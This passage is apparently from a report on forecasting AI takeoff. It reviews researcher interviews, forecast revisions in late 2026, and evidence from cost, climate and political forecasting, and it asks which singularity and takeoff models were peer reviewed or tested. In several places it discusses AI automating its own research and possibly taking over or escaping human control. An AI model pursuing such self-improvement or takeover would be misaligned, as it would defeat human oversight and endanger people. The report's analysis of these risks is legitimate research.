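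Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects alone. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since producing many ideas is easy.

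The main divide was between companies and universities. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another fail, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. Academics said decades of broken promises about AI had made their culture sceptical, and one said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

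Factors other than better information also shape both groups' positions. Company researchers have more information, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join these companies, which benefit from investors' excitement. Academics risk their reputations if they sound credulous, and many had hardly considered the question.

Field and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents AI researchers as a whole. It included a far higher share of people who had written about recursive self-improvement. One author devised the categories for the answers, and Claude assigned participants to positions for the charts. The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for how many held each position.

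### Forecasts revised in November 2026

Individual forecasts can reflect new evidence sooner than any survey. For example, Lifland and his colleagues moved their dates to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic.

Paul Christiano's change of tone attracted more attention, because he had long argued for a gradual takeoff. He was already alarmed before METR's report. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November he gave three days of talks and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and could take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

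This doesn't necessarily conflict with his 2018 essay, since a continuous takeoff can still be fast. It also doesn't predict when takeoff will happen. He gives no probability for "could take over", so an uneventful 2027 would not prove him wrong. Mowshowitz's forecast is slightly easier to check. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had come close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, assuming no attempt to slow down.

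These revisions are not independent of one another as evidence. The forecasters read one another's work, and in November they were largely reacting to a single report whose most important data is not public.

### How such forecasts have fared

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade it was made in. They also reported that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. Grace later found that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

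The first result casts some doubt on today's panels. AI Impacts' forecast date of 2042 was 18 years away when researchers gave it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 was 24 years away. But someone who predicts "in about twenty years" every decade will eventually be right, and a habit of saying so can't explain why AI Impacts' respondents said 45 years in 2016.

Recent errors have mostly been in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted long-term risks and nearer events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching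 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* warns that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts less so. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd judged that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

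The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. Respondents underestimated companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. People who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI closely and expect a great deal of it, which made their forecasts more accurate because progress was fast that year, but would have hurt their accuracy in a slow year.

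A good forecasting record over a year or two is weak evidence of accuracy over decades, partly because rival views often imply similar short-term predictions. If one forecaster thinks a quantity doubles every seven months and another thinks it doubles every four, their predictions for six months ahead differ by a factor of 1.6, a gap that luck or measurement error could hide. Their predictions for ten years ahead differ by a factor of more than 7,000. Forecasters also learn from prompt feedback, but nobody has had feedback on enough twenty-year forecasts to learn much from it.

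Short-run questions can also reward forecasters for always predicting that next year will resemble this one. They will usually be right, but they will miss an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who always predicts an explosion will be wrong every year until it comes, if it ever does. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts had similar scores on the short-run questions, but the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times as high. Their short-run accuracy gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

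The questions from that tournament that resolve in 2030 will allow a first test of whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasts made eight years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists this as an open question.

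## How long-range forecasts are tested in other fields

AI forecasters have a track record of only a few years, which is too short to show how reliable their predicted dates in the 2040s are. Researchers who study technology costs, the climate and world politics have had decades to check predictions and have developed fair ways to do it.

### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast has to be precise enough to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) gives examples of old forecasts that do and don't meet this standard. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4 per cent too high. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is too vague for anyone to tell whether it was right.

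To test forecasts stated as probabilities, researchers also need a way to score them. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, so they have no incentive to exaggerate. But everybody scores well on easy questions, so researchers compare forecasters with a naive benchmark, such as a rule that always predicts no change.

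Many outcomes are needed to test a forecaster's error ranges. If a forecaster gives 90 per cent ranges, about nine outcomes in ten should fall inside them. Ten outcomes are barely enough to check this, because a forecaster whose ranges capture only 70 per cent of outcomes would still have at least nine of the ten fall inside about 15 per cent of the time.

Hindcasts avoid the wait for new outcomes, but the people who build a model usually know what happened and may have chosen equations to fit it. Forecasts published in advance and scored later are better evidence. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes an American intelligence programme, scheduled for 2013 to 2015, that aimed to collect and score such forecasts on a large scale. About 10,000 experts would forecast some 1,000 scientific and technological events a year, and the organisers would score the forecasts against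 what happened and against rival methods.

### Falling technology costs

The best-tested long-range forecasts in technology concern costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and used hindcasts to compare six proposed laws for predicting costs. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A third law relates costs to annual production, and the other three are variants or combinations of these.

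Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. William Nordhaus proposed a law that combined the two. It fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. It probably had too many adjustable parameters.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If costs fall at a rate a and cumulative production grows at a rate g, then

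cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/g)

so each law implies the other. Only a change in the growth of production could show which one is right. Research labour and computing power at AI companies present the same difficulty, because both have grown together.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend μ plus a random shock, and that the effects of the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who estimates the trend from m yearly changes and extends it for τ years will make an error in the logarithm with variance

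K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and the second from having estimated the trend imperfectly. The second is larger once τ exceeds m, that is, once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. For a series that starts in 2019, as METR's time horizons do, that point is about seven years away.

Real shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond represent this with a number θ, and the variance becomes

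K²/(1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)]

For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, they estimated μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15 from 33 yearly changes, and used a θ of 0.63. With these values, the expression in the large square brackets equals 13.8 at five years and 82.9 at twenty. Multiplying it by 0.15²/1.397 and taking the square root gives the standard deviations in the table.

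| | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast, per watt | $0.50 | $0.11 |
| Standard deviation of the error in the logarithm | 0.47 | 1.16 |
| Range of two standard deviations either way | $0.19 to $1.28 | $0.01 to $1.12 |
| Chance that the price is above its 2013 level | 14% | 4% |

At twenty years, the top of the forecast range is about a hundred times the bottom, so the exact price is very uncertain. But the forecast probability that the price will have fallen is higher at twenty years than at five, because the trend has had more time to outweigh the shocks.

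Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of data to forecast up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted. But they had chosen θ to match those errors, and many of the hindcasts overlap. They had also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to leave out. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

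Both studies show that past trends can support useful forecasts with realistic error ranges. But the studies cover ordinary improvement, and the formula assumes that the trend stays constant. The trend did change for some of the 53 technologies, and the error ranges allow for changes of that size and frequency, but an intelligence explosion would be a much larger change.

### Climate models and observed warming

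Climate modellers calculate how the climate responds to greenhouse gases rather than just extending past temperatures, because the trend is changing. Their forecasts can therefore fail either because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with the warming observed from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming and three too little.

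That comparison mixes the two kinds of error. As RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out, a model with perfect physics would still have been wrong if its makers assumed a carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million in 2020, as some did. The second test therefore used radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Hausfather and colleagues calculated

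implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

for each projection and for the real climate. The factor 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming that a doubling would bring. On this test 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

James Hansen's 1988 projections illustrate the correction. The scenario he thought most plausible projected about 54 per cent more warming than occurred, but its forcing also rose 27 per cent faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves an excess of about 21 per cent, within the uncertainty. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Hansen's scenario scores 0.48 on temperature alone and 0.79 after the correction. The average for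 all 17 projections is 0.69 on both tests.

The correction can also show that a projection was accurate partly by luck. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scores 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on the response to forcing. Several early models ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their simulated climate respond too strongly to forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

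The 17 projections are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover much the same period of warming and three come from Hansen's paper alone. RealClimate adds that correcting for forcing is not straightforward, since some kinds of forcing warm the planet more than others and nobody knows the true forcing exactly. The early successes are still impressive, because scientists in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have wrongly predicted more cooling.

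The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, now includes this kind of check in its reports. *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart in its 2021 report, plots old projections against both time and forcing. The IPCC also relies on a project in which research groups around the world run their own models with the same assumed emissions, so that differences in the results come from the models. Since 2007, IPCC reports have used the average and spread of these runs.

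Agreement among the models can be misleading, because the groups that build them share ideas and sometimes computer code. The IPCC allows for this in its wording. It uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent, and separately rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In its 2013 report, the IPCC called the range covering 90 per cent of the model results for future warming only "likely", judging that the real uncertainty was larger than the disagreement between models.

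### Expert judgement at 5, 10 and 25 years

Many questions have neither a long series of data nor well-understood physics, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. In his main study, experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting changes in leadership, policy and the economy, and their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The study had almost no data beyond five years, though people often quote this remark as proof that longer forecasts are worthless. Muehlhauser also found the measured decline smaller than he had expected.

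A small set of longer forecasts became fully checkable in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change. Tetlock and his colleagues chose questions on which change is rare but possible. The table gives approximate Brier scores at 25 years, calculated from how often change occurred and from the paper's trend lines for the forecasters' errors.

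| Question | Always predict no change | Know the true rate of change in advance | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Forecasters therefore had some skill even 25 years ahead, though on borders they barely beat a rule based on the true rate of change. Experts did clearly better than others on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. Error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, so how quickly accuracy declines depends on the subject.

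This evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters could give probabilities only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, the experts' advantage grew in a scenario where Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022 and disappeared in one where there had been a nuclear war.

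Studies of technology forecasts cover more predictions but are harder to interpret. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features that might affect accuracy and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or had shorter horizons. Events that experts predicted were more likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods predicted the timing more accurately. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

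Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain why. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar pattern among 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication correct. Steady exponential improvement in chips may have made these forecasts easier. If so, their accuracy is weak evidence that forecasts would be reliable in a period when the rate of improvement itself changes.

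Fye and colleagues also report that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser doubts that benchmark. A random guess about whether a president will still be in office has a 50 per cent chance of being right, but there are no obvious odds for guessing the year of an invention.

Muehlhauser's search found few long-range forecasts that anyone could score reliably. Most gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident or well calibrated. Hardly any came with a benchmark, and the people who commissioned even the most prominent exercises never seem to have checked the results. Muehlhauser also paid for a new study of old forecasts, but its method led to odd verdicts, and Open Philanthropy's footnoted version of the review advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. We therefore have little evidence about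 whether skilled people can forecast general events decades ahead.

### The case for conservative forecasts

Because of this uncertainty, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two specialists in forecasting methods, and their colleague Andreas Graefe advise forecasters to be conservative, which means staying close to what people already know about the situation and about forecasting. This often means projecting a weaker trend when the trend is uncertain and averaging several methods. They found 150 experimental comparisons relevant to their guidelines and report that all of them supported the guidelines. Following a single guideline reduced error by 28 per cent on average.

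The general advice is sensible, but such a perfect record calls for caution, because the same people wrote the guidelines and decided which comparisons counted. Robert Fildes and Fotios Petropoulos questioned in a published commentary whether one rule could suit every situation. Most of the experiments also concern ordinary business and economic series, where large changes are rare.

Climate forecasting shows how the rule can go wrong. In 2009, Green, Armstrong and the physicist Willie Soon argued that a forecast of no change in temperature would be more accurate than the IPCC's projections. In part of their test, they took a warming rate that the IPCC had projected for a period of rapidly rising emissions and applied it to the years after 1850, when emissions were low. Hausfather and colleagues later used a method designed to prevent this mistake by assessing the physics in projections separately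 from the emissions assumptions. All 17 projections they tested beat the no-change forecast.

A conservative forecast can therefore be one that extends the recent trend or one based on well-tested knowledge of causes. Extending the trend is conservative if its causes stay the same. When they are known to be changing, a forecast based on that knowledge may have to predict a large change. It is unclear whether AI research is understood well enough for such a forecast, and the estimates of returns to research suggest that it is still understood far less well than climate physics.

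### When the event has no precedent

An intelligence explosion has never happened, so nobody can count how often earlier forecasts of one were right. This rules out some, but not all, of the tests used in other fields.

| Standard | For an event without precedent |
|---|---|
| A precise claim with a date and a probability | Possible |
| A naive benchmark | Possible, if forecasters agree on it beforehand |
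| Comparison of independent models | Possible, if the teams use the same inputs |
| Public scoring | Possible for earlier steps, but only one result for the event itself |
| Hindcasts | Possible only for parts of the model |
| A tested error range | Possible only for quantities with a past record |

Testing the parts of a takeoff model separately can be valuable. A modeller could give the model only the data up to 2023, then enter the growth in chips and staff since then and see whether it predicts the actual progress. This would separate errors about how AI research works from errors about how much companies would spend, much as Hausfather and colleagues separated errors in physics from errors in projected emissions. It would also reveal whether a model had made an accurate forecast only because its spending error offset another error.

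A model can fail as a whole even if each of its parts has passed its tests. It could describe research by people and AI together very well and fail once AI works alone. The population formula of 1960 had matched centuries of data before it failed. Climate scientists face a milder version of the problem, since they project warming beyond anything in the instrumental record. Their confidence comes largely from physics that other people have tested in laboratories and by satellite. Takeoff models are not based on a comparable body of tested laws.

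Discussion doesn't reliably settle such disagreements either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Tetlock and his co-authors propose that rival schools agree in advance on questions that divide them and on how much each result should change their minds.

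This can work even for a single event. Suppose one school gives an intelligence explosion a 60 per cent chance by a certain date and another gives it 5 per cent. If it happens by then, the odds that the first school is right should rise twelvefold. If it doesn't, they should fall by a factor of only 2.4, because the first school gave that outcome a 40 per cent chance. Testing the schools on several earlier questions on which they disagree would therefore help more than waiting for the final one, as long as the answers don't all depend on the same trend.

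A forecast may also be useful before anyone can score it. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), written to advise the American government, argues that a successful forecast doesn't have to be accurate, since nobody can know its accuracy in advance. That is reasonable for a warning that leads someone to prepare, but it is a poor defence of a precise date, which adds only a claim about timing to a vaguer warning.

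## Which singularity and takeoff models were peer reviewed and tested

Journals have published curves that end in a singularity and theories about when one could occur, but hardly any models that estimate takeoff speed. *Science* published the doomsday equation in 1960. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones in an edited book, derives conditions for a singularity. Davidson released his 2023 takeoff model as a report for Open Philanthropy and called it a draft in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The table compares these three works with ten others.

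| Work | Where and when it appeared | Date or speed | Data and code | Hindcast | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | *Science*, 1960 | Infinite population in 2026 | Formula printed | Informal | Later notes and papers |
| Kremer | *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1993 | Neither | Data printed | No, but tested on isolated regions | Referees, later critics |
| Johansen and Sornette | *Physica A*, 2001 | 2052 | Public data series | Partial, and the fit ending in 1970 disagreed | Referees |
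| Aghion and colleagues | Edited book, 2019 | Neither | None needed | No | Two public evaluations |
| Roodman | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 2047 | Both open | No, compared only with the data it was fitted to | Public comment |
| Nordhaus | *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, 2021 | About 2100 or later | Journal requires both | No, but tested on past data | Referees |
| Davidson | Open Philanthropy, 2023 | About 3 years | Both open | No | Public critique of the code |
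| Thorstad | *Philosophical Studies*, 2024 | Neither | None needed | Not applicable | Referees |
| *GATE* | Epoch AI preprint, 2025 | Dated growth paths | Public simulator | No | Two invited reviews |
| Davidson and Houlden | Forethought, 2025 | 60% chance of 3 years' progress in one | Program described in full | No | Readers' comments |
| AI 2027 timelines forecast | Website, 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | Code open | Only by a critic | Public critiques |
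| AI Futures Project's later model | Blog and website, 2025 | Both | Public simulator | No, but a later version failed a live test | Public comment |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Working paper, 2026 | Neither | Inputs listed | No | Comments from colleagues |

From Davidson's 2023 report onwards, every model in the table that gives a date or a speed came from a research institute or a small research group. None appeared in a journal or came with a hindcast of the whole model.

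There are exceptions in both directions. Two of the journal articles in the table name a year for the singularity, and Solomonoff's 1985 model, which estimates a takeoff speed, appeared in the journal *Human Systems Management*. Journals have also published philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion, including Chalmers's. But much of the theory has not been published in journals. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* and the 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on feedback between sectors are both working papers. Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, but that journal's editors commission most of its essays.

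One likely reason for the pattern is that referees can check a derivation or a fitted curve, but not a takeoff that hasn't happened. Work that hasn't appeared in a journal hasn't necessarily been rejected by one. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, recommended publishing it after revisions and thought a general-interest economics journal might accept it.

### What formal review covered

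Referees can approve a paper's methods without endorsing its forecast. Johansen and Sornette conceded that many dates fit their data almost equally well, so publication in *Physica A* was hardly an endorsement of 2052. Nordhaus's referees could examine how he estimated the elasticity of substitution, but his data ended by 2015 and are not informative about today's language models. Von Foerster's article may not have had outside referees, since journals did not yet use them routinely in 1960.

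Peer review doesn't remove confident opinions from sceptical papers either. Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", though he adds that others may disagree. His referees could judge whether he had answered Chalmers and Bostrom fairly, but they couldn't check his starting premise, that such fast growth is very improbable, the way they would check a proof.

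Some mathematical errors remained after formal publication. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research already in circulation, published an evaluation of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* under the same title. The economists Seth Benzell and Philip Trammell rated the chapter 80 and 92 out of 100. One author's website had already corrected five mistakes in the printed chapter, and Trammell found five more. None overturned the main conclusions. According to The Unjournal's summary, Trammell also caught an error in the proof that a singularity can occur without complete automation, and the authors have since posted a corrected proof.

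Trammell's more interesting criticism concerns a result that the chapter barely mentions. In the model from the section on growth theory, growth explodes if κ/(1−α) is larger than β. As machines take over all production, α approaches 1, and κ/(1−α) eventually exceeds any value of β. Full automation of both production and research therefore always leads to a finite-time singularity in this model, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought the chapter could have presented this as its main result. He also felt that it consistently ended its discussions with the obstacles to explosive growth.

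Benzell objected that the chapter assumes a constant saving rate. In his own models, young workers save out of their wages, while older owners of capital mostly spend. Automation moves income from the workers to the owners, so investment can fall, sometimes by enough to leave later generations poorer. The authors replied in 2023 that they agreed with all of the two evaluators' points.

### Reviews that institutes commissioned

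Some institutes publish reviews that they request from outside experts. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson concluded that growth of 30 per cent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. The report's reviewers included Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter that Trammell evaluated.

Benjamin Jones called growth of 30 per cent a year very unlikely in his *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per cent, so another tenfold rise had some precedent. Jones answered that the size of the first rise depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows well. If growth started at 0.03 per cent, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 per cent plausible. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used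 this objection to dismiss growth of 3 per cent, but he agreed to rely less on his argument from precedent.

Korinek pointed out in *Comments on GWP Growth* that gross domestic product counts what people consume and invest. An economy of AI systems could double every year while the human economy stagnated, or even shrank if the AI systems bid up the price of energy. Christiano's test, which uses world output, might then show no takeoff. Korinek also agreed that growth models cannot predict when transformative AI will arrive. Such a prediction would require evidence that technology has gradually been getting better at replacing labour, and he saw no clear sign of this in the data.

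Davidson revised the report after these comments and added that all the growth models might omit something important. But commissioned reviewers can't block publication, and Davidson kept his conclusion while acknowledging that two of them gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than he did. Readers can see this disagreement, which is an advantage over review at most journals.

GATE's two reviewers judged it very differently. Golub praised its treatment of hardware and software, and objected mainly to its use of a single fixed number for how far AI and people complement each other. AI that helps experienced staff today might later supervise or replace them, which he thought could significantly alter the model's predictions. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, called some of its assumptions "fatal" because in effect they ignored AI that is faster or better than people. GATE's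 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it.

Economics journals would probably have chosen referees more like Golub, and those referees might never have raised Greenblatt's objection. Neither reviewer tested the model against past data. At the launch of *GATE*, Epoch AI did warn against treating the model's outputs as precise quantitative predictions.

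### What readers found in the code

Epoch AI's public version of Davidson's 2023 model let readers look for assumptions that the report had not made prominent. One reader found that the code calculates the computing power needed for the easiest tasks from the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder than Davidson's best guess but leaves his figure for 20 per cent of tasks unchanged, the code makes the first 5 per cent about twelve times easier to automate. Investors then "wake up" two and a half years sooner, although nothing in the user's change justifies the earlier date.

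The same reader questioned Davidson's finding that, for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner. The model gets this result by widening the gap while holding every other input fixed. In reality, whatever widened the gap might also make AI more expensive to adopt or harder to use in research, which could delay full automation. This objection seems right, and it applies to any result a modeller gets by changing one input at a time.

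Open code helps only if someone reads it closely. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who had already gone through the code of the AI 2027 timelines forecast reports distrusting the accelerating curve enough to give it a probability of about zero. That reader still missed several of the problems that titotal later reported in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique was a blog post and was not peer reviewed, though Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication.

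Few people outside this small field have checked the models. Korinek reviewed Davidson's 2021 report and gave feedback on GATE. He and Houlden, Davidson's co-author at Forethought, also commented on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Trammell and Basil Halperin co-wrote that paper, and Halperin wrote another with Davidson. These people are well qualified, and some of them disagree strongly. But many of their models start from the same equation for how research produces ideas, so agreement among their results is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups using different equations would be.

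### The defence of unreviewed models

Forecasters have good reasons not to wait for journal publication, because a forecast held back for two years of review could be out of date by the time it appeared. Nordhaus circulated his paper in 2015, and the journal version came out in 2021. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates four times in less than two years.

This argument applies only to slow review. Greenblatt needed only an afternoon to identify what he saw as GATE's main flaw. An institute could pay several reviewers for a week each, ask at least one of them to rerun the code, and still publish within two months.

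A second defence is that explicit assumptions are better than hidden ones. The AI Futures Project compares its scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict a war precisely but can leave planners better prepared. Golub makes a similar point about GATE, that writing down equations gives people "a starting point to argue about". Both are right, and a date announced without stated assumptions gives critics far less to examine. But this is a reason to publish the model, not to believe its output. The war game comparison is also limited, because war games don't usually produce a median date for the invasion.

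Modellers should still test the components of their models, even if nobody can hindcast an event without precedent. For example, the estimate that training efficiency for language models doubles every eight months came from data that end in 2023. It implies a gain of about 1,400-fold from 2019 to 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's score after pretraining fell 700-fold over that period, which is one doubling fewer. The estimate did fairly well, though only about three of the seven years came after its data ended, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The comparison also tests only how fast algorithms improved, not whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

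Forecasters can also record predictions about the near future and score them later. The AI Futures Project has done more of this than most. METR's report on Anthropic tested the project's August 2026 model in this way within three months, and the model did badly. One bad result doesn't refute a model, but this test was more demanding than any hindcast in the table because nobody could have adjusted the equations to fit the result.

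The choice of question matters, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it, so they could predict the same scores for next year and the results wouldn't show who is right. They would learn more by predicting how much faster an AI company's research will go a year from now, with the method of measurement fixed in advance.

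### The International AI Safety Report

AI has no body like the IPCC that compares takeoff models and rates the evidence for them. The nearest counterpart is the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, which came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report presents three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

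That range is reasonable, but it covers almost every serious view about the next few years. The writers don't say how likely each path is, which the IPCC's scale would require. The report also lacks a set of model runs based on the same inputs and a record of how earlier projections turned out.

The runs would not be hard to organise. Several teams could enter the same growth in chips, staff and research spending into their models, then publish the spread of their results. GATE would need some changes first, because it calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. Assessors would also have to allow for more uncertainty than the spread showed, as the IPCC does, because many of the modellers share ideas and co-authors. The comparison could be published between full editions of the safety report, since its organisers issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025.
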